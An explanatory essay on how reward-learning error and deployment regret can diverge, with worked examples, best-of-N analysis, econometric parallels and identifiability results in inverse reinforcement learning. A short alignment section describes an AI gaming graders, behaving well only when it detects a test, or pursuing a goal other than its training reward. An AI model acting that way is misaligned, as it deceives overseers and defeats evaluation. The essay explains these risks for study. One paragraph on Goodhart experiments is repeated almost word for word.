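# When accurate reward parameters and low deployment regret come apart

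## What reward error and regret measure, and how they can disagree

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their behavior or stated preferences. It represents what they want as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for what people want more. Engineers then build a system that acts to collect as much reward as it can. They use this approach for route planners, robots and chatbots because nobody knows how to write a formula by hand for a pleasant drive or a helpful answer.

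There are two common ways to judge a learned reward function. One is to measure its error by comparing its outputs or parameters with the true ones. The other is to measure regret, which is how much true value a system loses by acting on the learned function instead of making the best possible choice. The two measures often roughly agree, but a system can make the worst possible choice using a reward function that is almost perfectly accurate, or the best one using a reward function that is wrong about nearly everything.

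### Policies, returns and where learned rewards come from

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process. It has states (the situations a decision maker can be in), actions, transition dynamics (the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy, written π, is a decision rule that fixes how likely each action is in each state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the discounted return of that stream is

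r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. Because outcomes are partly random, a policy's value is its average return, J(π). The best policy has the highest J.

A simpler version is usually enough for chatbots. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and there are no later steps. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that many methods treat prompts as independent in this way. J(π) is then the average reward of the policy's answers.

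Reward parameters are the numbers that specify a particular reward function. In the simplest case, they are weights on features, such as the minutes a drive takes or the hills on its route. Researchers estimate them mostly from demonstrations or pairwise comparisons.

Demonstrations are records of what people did, and working back from them to a reward function is inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be its largest published application. A team working with Google Maps data fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. (Economists do much the same under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and have long argued about when preferences are worth recovering at all.)

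In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of picking answer 1 over answer 2 depends only on the gap between their rewards:

chance of picking answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of one gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a gap of three gives it a 95% chance. Fitting means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Engineers call the fitted function a reward model when it scores a language model's answers.

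### Reward error and regret

Reward error has several definitions. Mean absolute error is the average gap between the learned score and the true reward. Mean squared error averages the squared gaps, so large gaps count more. Ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, regardless of the size of the gaps. Benchmarks grade reward models mostly by ranking accuracy (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*).

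One can also measure error in the parameters directly, but the harm an error does depends on the feature value it multiplies. Suppose the learned weight on an answer's length is off by 0.01 per word. The score of a ten-word answer is then off by 0.1, and that of a thousand-word answer by 10. If all the available answers have the same length, the weight could be off by any amount without changing which one is chosen.

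Regret has a simpler formula:

regret of π = J(π*) − J(π)

Here π* is the best available policy, π is the policy the system uses, and both values of J are computed with the true reward. The learned reward affects regret only through the policy derived from it.

Because regret comes in the units of the reward, doubling every reward doubles the regret. Dividing by the range of achievable values, max J − min J, removes the units. This normalised regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, scale regret by the same range, and they explain why plain distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to it. Multiplying a reward function by 100 leaves every choice as it was, though the new numbers lie far from the old. A reward function with tiny values, on the other hand, lies very close to its own negative, and a system acting on the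 negative would do the exact opposite. (They go on to construct distances that do track regret.)

J also depends on the transition dynamics, the starting states and the available actions, so regret can change from one setting to another. A route planner fitted to summer traffic may have no regret in summer but high regret in snow. Deployment regret is the planner's regret in the setting where people use it, rather than where it learned the reward. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a new environment's dynamics when evaluating a learned reward for that environment.

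### A thousand answers to one prompt

Suppose a chatbot can give a thousand different answers to a prompt, and their true rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 10.

Learned reward A is exact for 999 of the 1,000 answers. Its one error is on the worst answer, which has a true reward of 0 but gets a score of 11. The mean absolute error is therefore 11/1,000, or 0.011. Of the 499,500 possible pairs of answers, A misorders only the 999 that include the worst answer, so its ranking accuracy is 99.8%. But a system that gives the highest-scoring answer will give the worst one. Its regret is then 10 − 0 = 10, and its normalised regret is 1, the maximum.

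Learned reward B gives the best answer its correct score of 10 but reverses the other 999 scores, so the worst answer gets 9.99 and the second best gets 0. The mean absolute error is about 5, whereas a function that gave every answer a 5 would have an error of 2.5. Only the 999 pairs that include the best answer are in the right order, so ranking accuracy is 0.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best answer still has the highest score, so regret is 0.

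Choosing the answer with the highest learned reward depends only on which answer ranks first. Averages over a thousand answers, or over half a million pairs, are barely affected by which answer that is. Liu and colleagues make the more general point that the loss of true value at the answer optimisation selects is what matters, and that optimisation can concentrate on the answers whose learned reward is too high.

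Both results also depend on which answers are available, so regret can change even when the learned reward doesn't. If the chatbot could not produce the worst answer during testing, then with A it would pick the best answer, and regret in the training setting would be 0. If a later version could produce the worst answer, deployment regret would be 10. With B, regret would rise from 0 to 9.99 if a rule blocked the best answer after release, because the worst answer would then have the highest remaining score.

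### Choosing from a sample

Few systems compare every possible answer. A common shortcut is best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from the model, scores them with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one.

Suppose the system draws N = 16 answers independently and uniformly from the thousand. The sample includes the answer that A overrates with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. In that case, the system returns that answer and gets a true reward of 0. Otherwise it returns the best of the sixteen, whose true reward averages about 9.4. The expected true reward with A is therefore about 9.3. With B, the system has a 1.6% chance of drawing the best of the thousand answers and returning it. Otherwise it returns the worst of the sixteen, whose true reward averages about 0.6, so the expected true reward with B is about 0.7. Selecting with the true reward itself would yield an average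 of 9.4.

So the reward function with the greatest possible regret under full search is now nearly as good as the truth, and the one with no regret is dreadful. Larger samples turn things round again:

| Answers drawn | Selecting with the true reward | Selecting with A | Selecting with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 16 | 9.42 | 9.27 | 0.73 |
| 31 | 9.69 | 9.40 | 0.60 |
| 256 | 9.97 | 7.71 | 2.29 |
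| 1,000 | 9.99 | 3.67 | 6.33 |
| Full search | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A does best at 31 draws and declines from there. B overtakes it at roughly 700.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact formula for such curves. Line the answers up by learned score, from position 0 for the lowest to position 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true reward at position u. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

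V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

The weight N·u^(N−1) is flat when N is 1 and concentrates at the top of the ranking as N grows. At N = 64, nearly half of it lies above the 99th percentile. This limits how much a rare flaw can matter. If a flaw affects only the top fraction δ of the ranking, it changes V(N) by at most N·δ times the range of the rewards. For A, this bound is 16 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.16, and the actual loss in the table is 0.15. A flaw in one answer per thousand starts to dominate only when N approaches a thousand. A team that tests with sixteen draws and deploys with a thousand would get no warning, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of test answers can rule out a decline at values of N larger than the pool.

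Some released reward models have flaws of this sort, though such flaws do not seem typical. Gui and colleagues examined 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the answers scored in the top eighth were worse than average, and all six involved the same code-writing task. With Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at N = 2 sampled answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower by N = 32. With Starling-7B, sampling more than one answer only lowered that share, by as much as 16.5 points.

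Average error is not useless here, but it needs a companion. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure regret against a comparison policy of one's choosing. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, they show that once N is large enough the regret of best-of-N is at most about

C/N + √(N·ε²)

where ε² is the mean squared error over the model's own answers. C is the coverage: how many times likelier the comparison policy is than the model to give an answer, averaged over the comparison policy's answers. C/N shrinks as N grows, because a bigger sample is likelier to contain something good. √(N·ε²) grows, because a bigger sample is also likelier to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. This growth is not just slack in the proof, since Huang and colleagues construct cases where regret really does rise at that rate.

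They also show that no method of sampling and scoring can guarantee regret much below √(C·ε²). For A the mean squared error is 121/1,000 = 0.121. A comparison policy that always gives the best answer has C = 1,000, and √(1,000 × 0.121) is 11, which exceeds the whole range of the rewards, so A's small average error guarantees nothing against that policy. The error is of some use against a policy that picks at random among the best hundred answers, because C is then 10 and the figure drops to 1.1.

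In the table, even choosing by the true reward among sixteen draws falls 0.58 short of the best answer, and no improvement in the reward model could recover that. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines regret for chatbots against the best policy that moves no further from the starting model, and normalises it by the range of values within that limit. Movement is measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-N the usual formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 for sixteen draws and 5 for 405. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test over that whole span, with small Gemma models and three reward models. Of the three, the ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model gave its own selections the highest scores, but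 a separate model standing in for true human preference rated those selections lowest.

### Training instead of selecting

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy is always optimal for it, as Razin and colleagues note. But policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train a chatbot against a reward model, adjust the chatbot step by step towards higher-scoring answers, and the size of each step depends on how far apart the scores are. If the answers the chatbot tends to give all score nearly the same, training barely changes it, even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

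Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a simplified language model. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. There is also a reward model with which training achieves the same gain quickly, though its ranking accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible answers. For a thousand answers, that limit is 0.2%, the same as B's accuracy. The second model speeds up training by scoring one good answer far above all the others.

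Razin and colleagues' experiments support this. They took a stand-in for the true reward and compressed its scores without changing their order. A chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly under this perfectly accurate reward model than under less accurate ones, which ordered 59 to 66% of the chatbot's own answers correctly. Over longer training, though, the gains from the less accurate models level off sooner and can reverse. They also found that the reward model that worked best for one chatbot was not always the best for another, so the optimiser's starting point matters.

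Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of deliberately flipped labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. The rank correlation between ranking accuracy and their estimate of regret was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Accuracy and regret were therefore related, but reward models of similar accuracy still led to quite different regrets.

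In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised an imperfect reward increasingly hard in small simulated environments and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell, as it does with A in the table. The exact percentage depends on how they generated their random reward functions, so I would not apply it to chatbots.

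The exact share reflects how they generated their random reward functions, so it does not carry over to chatbots.

Regret depends on the optimiser and the setting as well as the learned reward, so a regret figure is incomplete without both. Reward error can substitute for regret only under certain conditions. For full search, one such condition is a limit on the largest error rather than the average. If no score is off by more than e, the highest-scoring answer is at most 2e worse than the best one, because its score is at least as high as the best answer's and each of the two scores is off by at most e. For A, e is 11, so the limit is 22, which excludes nothing on a scale of 10. Low regret doesn't imply accurate scores either. B's zero regret under full search shows that its top-scoring answer is the best one, but not whether the other 999 scores are accurate.

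## Decide what the learned reward will be used for

B's 999 wrong scores are harmless if a team only ever shows the top answer, but they matter if the team wants to know how good the second-best answer is.

Economists have argued about a similar choice since the 1940s. Structural work estimates the preferences and constraints behind people's behavior, while reduced-form work measures the behavior itself, or an intervention's effect on it, without estimating the preferences. Much of the disagreement is about which questions economists should try to answer, although it usually sounds like one about statistical methods. Heckman (1999) noted in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* that economists who rely on natural experiments (events that happen to sort people almost at random) use them to interpret data and analyze existing interventions. Structural econometrics began with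 the aim of forecasting the effects of interventions that nobody had tried, which those economists regard as impossible.

### Marschak's maxim

In 1953 Jacob Marschak pointed out that many practical questions don't require a full account of anyone's preferences. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, turned this into a rule he calls Marschak's maxim, which is to estimate only the combinations of parameters that the question requires, as long as those combinations stay fixed under the change being studied. These combinations are often much easier to determine than the separate parameters.

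Suppose commuters choose each morning between a toll bridge and a free road. The reward for taking the bridge, relative to the free road, is

r = a·m − b·t + k

where m is the number of minutes the bridge saves, t is the toll in dollars, and k is how much commuters like or dislike the bridge itself. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of taking the bridge is 1/(1 + e^−r). The toll has always been $4. A researcher with unlimited records finds that 50% of commuters take the bridge when it saves 10 minutes, and 73% when it saves 15.

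These shares fix a at 0.2 and k − 4b at −2, but they don't fix b or k separately, because the toll never changed. The records fit perfectly if commuters are toll-averse, with b = 0.5 and k = 0. They fit just as well if commuters are bridge-averse and hardly mind the toll, with b = 0.1 and k = −1.6.

| Question | Toll-averse commuters | Bridge-averse commuters |
|---|---|---|
| Share taking the bridge: $4 toll, 10 minutes saved | 50% | 50% |
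| Share taking the bridge: $4 toll, 20 minutes saved | 88% | 88% |
| Saving above which the bridge is better: $4 toll | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Share taking the bridge: $2 toll, 10 minutes saved | 73% | 55% |
| Saving above which the bridge is better: $2 toll | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Value of a minute saved | $0.40 | $2.00 |

The researcher can answer the first question by counting, without a model. The second requires a and the combination k − 4b, and the researcher has both. An app that recommends a route at today's toll needs only the 10-minute threshold, which it could have right even if a, b and k were all wrong. But every question about a different toll, or about money, depends on b, which the researcher can't learn from any number of mornings with a $4 toll.

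Galiani and Pantano (2021) make the same distinction in *Structural Models* for research on work and wages. An economist who wants to know how wages affect hours can look for wage changes unrelated to workers' tastes and measure the response directly. But if a government is about to introduce its first income tax, with several brackets and sudden jumps between them, nobody has yet responded to anything like it, so the economist may have to estimate how people trade income against leisure.

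### Structural relative to which changes?

The economist Leonid Hurwicz gave the definition behind this in 1962. As Heckman explains it, a relationship is structural if it stays the same under a certain class of interventions, so it can be used to make forecasts for that class. A model is therefore structural only with respect to particular interventions. The fitted formula r = 0.2m − 2 is structural for changes in travel time but not for changes in the toll, because the −2 includes the old toll. Likewise, a developer's claim that a learned reward is robust can be checked only once they name the changes it is supposed to withstand.

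Robert Lucas made the best-known use of this idea in 1976, against the large forecasting models that macroeconomists then relied on. The models' equations summarized how households and firms had behaved in the past. But people choose their behavior based on the conditions they expect, so an intervention that changes those conditions will change the equations too. Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, credits this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, with largely discrediting the old models and encouraging structural ones. Ragnar Frisch had already criticized Jan Tinbergen's equations on similar grounds in 1938.

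In a Markov decision process, the best policy depends on the reward function, the transition dynamics and the discount factor. If the dynamics change, the best policy can change even if the reward function doesn't. Someone who recorded only the old policy can't work out the new one.

Denmark's tax on new cars shows why the structural approach is attractive. The tax has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so past changes offer little basis for predicting the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe how a team that included Rust estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax, then computed what would happen under different taxes. In these calculations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

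Such a forecast depends on the assumption that preferences stay fixed. Rust, though a structural econometrician, warns that there may be no parameters that stay fixed under every intervention. Commuters who cross the bridge daily after a toll cut might come to like it, and then k would change as well. In 1999 Heckman wrote that economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters, and he called the structural approach's record mixed at best.

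### The 2010 debate

Some economists had already given up on structural work by then, partly because of a test that Robert LaLonde published in 1986. A randomised experiment had given a trustworthy estimate of a job-training programme's effect, and LaLonde checked whether standard methods could reproduce it without the randomisation. Their estimates differed too much from the experiment's, and from one another, to be useful. Economists still disagree about what to conclude. According to Heckman, the models that pass a check against pre-programme data match the experiment closely. Todd and Wolpin (2020), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, write that such checks still left a wide range of estimates.

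In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke announced a "credibility revolution" in empirical economics and attributed it to better research design, meaning real experiments and well-chosen natural ones. They complained, in a phrase Rust quotes, that older work showed a "distressing lack of robustness to changes in key assumptions". They also objected that economists who study industries simulated the effects of mergers but seldom checked the simulated prices against what happened after real mergers. Their case is strong because a randomised comparison requires few assumptions about why people act as they do, which leaves fewer that could be wrong.

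Keane had already disputed that last point in *Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics*, a conference address about earlier work of the same kind. He argued that reduced-form work makes just as many assumptions but leaves them unstated. His example was the lottery that decided which American men the army could draft for the Vietnam War, a case that ought to favour reduced-form work. Angrist had compared men with and without draft-eligible numbers, and divided the difference in their average earnings by the difference in the shares who served. By this calculation, service lowered white veterans' later earnings by about 15%.

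Keane then imagines that every man would earn $100 without serving. A fifth of them would earn $120 after service, and they volunteer whatever their number. The other four-fifths would earn $80 after service and serve only if drafted, as one in five of those with eligible numbers are. Average earnings are then $100.80 in the eligible group and $104 in the other, and the shares who serve are 36% and 20%. Dividing the earnings difference, −$3.20, by the difference in service rates, 0.16, gives a loss of $20. But the average effect of service across all men is a loss of $12.

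The $20 is correct for men who serve only under compulsion, but wrong as the effect of service on the average man, and the randomness of the lottery doesn't settle which of these someone wanted to know. The figure also doesn't separate the effects of interrupted schooling, lost work experience and injury, which matters to anyone designing help for veterans. Keane's example shows that a clean research design can estimate something different from what people think it estimates, but not that a structural model of schooling, enlistment and wages would rest on safer assumptions. In the 2010 exchange, *A Structural Perspective on the Experimentalist School* (Keane, 2010) made the more modest complaint that experimentalist work conveys a "false sense of certainty."

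Responding to Keane's conference address, Rust (2010) argued that every economic model is false if read literally, so a model should be judged by whether it fits the data and forecasts new cases better than its competitors. He accepted that statistical models without preferences have their place, but noted that they typically can't address people's welfare or their response to untried interventions. By 2014 he was more cautious, and thought it was still unclear whether structural models had made forecasts significantly more accurate.

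*Taking the Dogma out of Econometrics* (Nevo and Whinston, 2010) describes structural analysis and credible research design as complements, in passages reproduced in *IO vs Labor Economics*, The Incidental Economist's blog post on the exchange. Good design establishes how people responded to a past change, and a structural model uses that response to predict the effect of a different change. On the toll bridge, a week of randomly assigned discounts would reveal b. The formula could then predict traffic at tolls the bridge has never charged, provided that the response to the toll is a straight line.

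### Using as much structure as the question requires

Raj Chetty's 2009 survey named one compromise the "sufficient statistics" approach. The researcher uses an economic model to identify the few measurable responses that are enough to answer a question about welfare, then estimates only those. Heckman lists Arnold Harberger's work from 1964 as an early example. Suppose a $4 tax on a product lowers its yearly sales from 1,000 to 800. The 200 buyers who drop out each valued the product at between $0 and $4 more than it cost to make, or about $2 more on average. The tax therefore destroys about $400 of value, not counting the money it moves from buyers to the government.

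The calculation doesn't require knowing why people like the product or how they'd spend a pay rise. But it does assume that production costs are constant, that demand falls in roughly a straight line as the price rises, and that making the product harms no one else. It also applies only to the $4 tax, because a $20 tax could drive away buyers whose response to the smaller tax reveals little about how they'd respond to the larger one.

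Heckman's compromise is to take an estimate from a natural experiment, such as Angrist's, and add a model of who chooses to take part. With this model, he can identify whose gain or loss the estimate measures and extend the result to some interventions that would affect other people. This reverses the habit he criticises of picking a method first and then treating whatever it estimates as the effect of interest.

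Todd and Wolpin start from structural models and use experiments to make them more believable. A researcher can fit a model to the control group alone and check its predictions against what the treatment group did, or fit it to both groups so that the random variation helps determine the parameters. The researcher can also do the first as a test and then refit the model with everyone. Either way, the experimenters must have recorded the circumstances that people weigh when they decide, as the Mexican government did in its PROGRESA trial of payments to families. The benefit is that a researcher can use the fitted model to compare many versions of a programme, whereas trials are expensive and most test only one.

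Reward learners could do the same. A team that can randomise some feature of its setting, such as the toll, can hold out the data from that experiment, fit a reward to the remaining data, and check whether it predicts the response to the change.

### Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

Rawat and Rust point out that machine learning has its own version of the divide. Imitation learning, which corresponds to reduced-form work, fits a policy directly to records of what people did in each state, without assuming that they chose well. Inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to structural estimation.

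Marschak's maxim applies here too. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the minutes and hills on a route. A policy's return is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. If an agent's totals match an expert's, their returns match too, whatever the weights are. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used this fact in 2004 to imitate experts without identifying the weights.

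Fitting a reward function doesn't guarantee learning more than an imitator would. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that people take it in that state. The standard agent in inverse reinforcement learning gets a bonus for varied behavior and picks actions with higher values more often. With this reward, it reproduces people's behavior exactly. It would behave the same way under any other dynamics, because every state has a value of exactly zero once the bonus is included, so the agent never has a reason to prefer one future to another. The model therefore implies that people don't adapt to changes in the dynamics.

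The parallel fails when it comes to aims. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, which tries to understand the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, which tries to act in it. An economist who estimates commuters' preferences usually wants to predict those same commuters. An AI developer wants to build an agent that serves them. (The aims don't always follow the field. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used an inverse reinforcement learning method to forecast how readers of serial fiction would respond to different paywalls.)

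This difference affects how much harm an error can do. Danish drivers act on their own preferences, so an error in an economist's estimate of those preferences makes a forecast less accurate but doesn't change how anyone drives unless the government relies on the estimate. An AI agent acts on the estimate itself, so it can seek out the errors, as the system using reward A did.

The two aims also call for different treatment of choices that look wrong. When the bridge saves 15 minutes, its reward is 1 higher than the free road's, but 27% of commuters still take the free road. A forecaster has to include that 27% in the prediction, while a developer has to know why those commuters chose the free road. Econometricians usually assume that they had a reason the researcher doesn't know about, such as an errand on the way. Inverse reinforcement learning more often treats the variation as part of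 how people choose, and some versions treat it as error.

If the 27% are making mistakes, an agent that always takes the bridge earns a reward of 1, while one that copies people's mixture of choices earns 0.73. If they have errands, always taking the bridge still earns 1, but commuters who choose for themselves earn log(1 + e), or 1.31, on average by the standard formula for this model, because each takes the free road only when it suits them. So although the records are identical in both cases, the planner should overrule commuters if they are making mistakes and leave the choice to them if they have errands.

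### What each use requires

To copy behavior in the same setting, it's enough to know the policy in the states that will come up. Rawat and Rust think one study of taxi routes in Shanghai succeeded because it only had to match observed trips on a predictable road network. A developer may still prefer to fit a reward, because a few weights can describe thousands of choices. An early model of this kind correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out taxi routes in Pittsburgh. The weights don't have to be accurate as long as the copy behaves like the original. But a copy has the original's faults, and sometimes more. When one team added reinforcement learning to imitation for self-driving cars, safety failures were 38% lower than with imitation alone.

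An agent that optimises the learned reward in the same setting can do better than the people in the records, which is the aim of the Google Maps route recommendations. The reward must rank the best options first among those the agent can reach. Its scale doesn't matter for this, nor do errors on options that never come near the top, but leaving out something people care about does. In one racing study, agents rewarded for fast laps matched human speed but controlled the car quite differently, which is fine for setting a lap record but perhaps not for carrying a passenger.

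The learned reward has to meet a much higher standard if the agent will act under new dynamics or with new actions, because the developer must then separate what people want from the circumstances in which they pursued it. Rawat and Rust report an experiment with a simulated four-legged ant whose designers disabled two of its legs after training. An ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, but the ant could learn to crawl using a reward from a second method, which had tried to separate the reward from the old dynamics. The same problem could arise for a car that learns its reward in city traffic and then drives in the country. Even with the right reward, the car can drive badly if it plans with a poor model of country roads.

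A learned reward may also not be enough to predict choices when a new action is added. Suppose the city adds a ferry that costs $3 and saves 12 minutes compared with the free road. If commuters are toll-averse, 71% of those choosing between the ferry and the free road would take the ferry. Among bridge-averse commuters making the same choice, 89% would take it if they dislike only the bridge, and 62% would if they dislike crossing water. The constant k describes a bridge, and by itself it doesn't determine how commuters would value a ferry. Forecasters address this by describing each option through features that old and new options share. Daniel McFadden used a model of this general type to forecast demand for San Francisco's BART trains before the system existed.

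Measuring welfare requires knowing the size of reward differences in units comparable with costs. Suppose a project would save 10 minutes a day for each of 50,000 commuters. The project is worth $200,000 a day if they are toll-averse and $1 million if they are bridge-averse, although a route app would treat them the same either way at the present toll. Measuring welfare also requires assuming that people's choices reflect what is good for them. Heckman distinguishes the benefits people expect when they choose an option from those they experience afterwards. Students, for example, choose a course for benefits they expect but may not get. Similarly, a person who picks the more flattering of two chatbot answers shows only which one appealed to them at the time.

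Harberger's calculation uses sufficient statistics to assess welfare without recovering anyone's full preferences. Rawat and Rust's claim that reduced-form models can't assess welfare is therefore too strong if it includes sufficient-statistics methods. Harberger's calculation still needs an economic model to justify it, though, and it works best for interventions close to those already in the data.

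The most demanding use is identifying an agent's goals, as when a researcher watches an AI agent and tries to infer the reward it pursues. In the other four uses the reward function is a means to something else, but here it is the result the researcher wants. The data and assumptions must therefore rule out every other reward function that would lead to different behavior in some setting that matters. The researcher must also assume that the agent has stable goals, and Rust raises a similar doubt about economic parameters. Training an agent on an accurate reward function doesn't establish that it pursues that reward, because it may have learned to pursue something else that earned high reward during training.

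### Parameters or outcomes?

People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, have a good reason to care about reward parameters, because good behavior in tests is compatible with several goals. For example, one chatbot might aim to give true answers and another to give answers its graders will believe. Both do equally well while the graders can check everything, but their answers differ on questions that are too hard for the graders, which may be the questions people most want help with. An agent that recognised a test could also behave well just to pass it. Measured regret would be zero in all these cases, so it would not reveal which goal the system had.

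The ant is a small, real example of the problem. Its trainers couldn't tell from watching it walk normally on four legs whether it would cope with two.

On the other hand, a system helps or hurts people through what it does. If the route is the same, it doesn't matter to a passenger whether a weight inside the route planner is 0.2 or 0.3. For a function as large as Google's, comparing individual weights may not make sense, because two neural networks with quite different weights can compute the same scores. And as with reward A, a function can be nearly exact and still lead to the worst choice. Rust's standard from 2010 fits this view well, since it prefers whichever model forecasts new cases best, without asking whether its parameters are the true ones.

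A developer can measure regret only in settings that resemble deployment closely enough for a test, and only where someone can tell which outcome was better. To expect the same result elsewhere, the developer has to assume that something stays fixed between the test and the new setting. This is a structural assumption in Hurwicz's sense, even if nobody writes down a reward function. So someone who cares only about outcomes can still need certain parameters, for the same reason that a toll authority needs b.

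Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how well developers can list the settings their system will face. They can do this fairly well for a route planner in one city, so direct tests of its routes should count most. They can't for an agent that will get new tools and deal with people who adapt to it, and there the alignment argument is much stronger. But that argument only supports learning the combinations of parameters that would matter in the new settings, not every parameter, and the available data may not be enough to recover those combinations.

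A team should therefore write down how it intends to use the reward, and under what changes the reward must still work, before it collects any data. If those changes include a different toll and every record comes from a morning when the toll was $4, a better method of fitting the reward won't help. The team has to vary the toll, find people who have paid a different one, or justify an assumption about b.

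## Work out what the data can identify

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. It is partially identified if they rule out some values but leave more than one. On the toll bridge, even unlimited records could not determine b, because the toll never changed. Data determine even less when a choice also affects what happens later, since a person may take an action for its immediate payoff or for what it leads to.

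Suppose the manager of a bus company decides each month whether to keep a bus's engine or replace it. This example is based on Rust's 1987 study, the standard example in dynamic discrete choice, but has made-up numbers and far fewer states. The engine is either new or old. Next month it will be old if the manager keeps it and new if the manager replaces it. A researcher with unlimited records finds that the manager keeps a new engine 90% of the time and an old one 50% of the time.

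The researcher wants to estimate four payoffs, for keeping and for replacing a new engine and an old one. The records provide only two independent choice probabilities, one for each engine age, because the chance of replacing is one minus the chance of keeping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that any problem of this kind with X states and A actions has AX unknown payoffs but only (A−1)X independent choice probabilities, which is X too few. Longer records make the estimates of these probabilities more precise but don't increase their number.

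X restrictions therefore have to come from outside the data. Rawat and Rust credit this result to Rust's work from 1994 and a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, among others. The count is optimistic because it assumes the researcher already knows the transition dynamics, the discount factor and how noisy the choices are.

### From choice probabilities to action values

The value of an action combines its immediate reward with the discounted value of the state it leads to:

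Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and V is the value of being in a state. Econometricians treat the manager's private reasons, like the commuters' errands, as random shocks to the value of each action. They usually assume that these shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a shock below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

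The manager takes action a if its total value, shock included, is the highest. For that to happen at a total of x, action a must have a total of x and every other action must have less. Multiplying these chances gives

e^Q(s,a) · e^(−x) · exp(−S·e^(−x))

where S is the sum of e^Q(s,b) over all the actions b. Integrating over x gives the softmax rule:

π(a|s) = e^Q(s,a) / S

With two options and no future rewards, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the shocks average zero, the average total of the winning action is V(s) = log S.

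Inverse reinforcement learning usually derives the same rule without shocks. The agent chooses action probabilities q to maximize the average action value plus a bonus for variety, −Σ q·log q. At the maximum, log q equals the action's value plus a constant, which is the softmax rule. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two versions produce the same behavior, so we can't tell them apart from any record of states and actions.

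Taking logs and subtracting gives

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

Choices identify differences in action values within each state. For a new engine, keeping is worth log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, more than replacing. For an old engine, the two are worth the same. That could be because running an old engine and replacing it are both cheap, or because both are expensive. The records don't separate an action's immediate cost from its future value.

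### Why potential shaping leaves behavior unchanged

Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, known as its potential, and change the reward to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. To prove that it changes no choice, guess that every action value in state s falls by Φ(s). Then S shrinks by a factor of e^Φ(s), so V(s) also falls by Φ(s). Putting this into the definition of an action value gives

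r(s,a) + γ·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γ·E[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The Φ(s′) terms cancel, so the guess satisfies the equation. It is the only solution, because each application of the equation shrinks the gap between any two candidates to at most γ times its previous size. The values of all actions in a state fall by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change. The proof also works for someone who always takes the best action, with a maximum in place of log S.

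According to Kang, Magnac and Thesmar proved that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in such a model. The softmax rule shows why. It implies that log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and rearranging this gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]

Cao and colleagues prove that V can take any values here, and that each choice of values gives exactly one reward function that fits. These values are the X missing numbers from the count.

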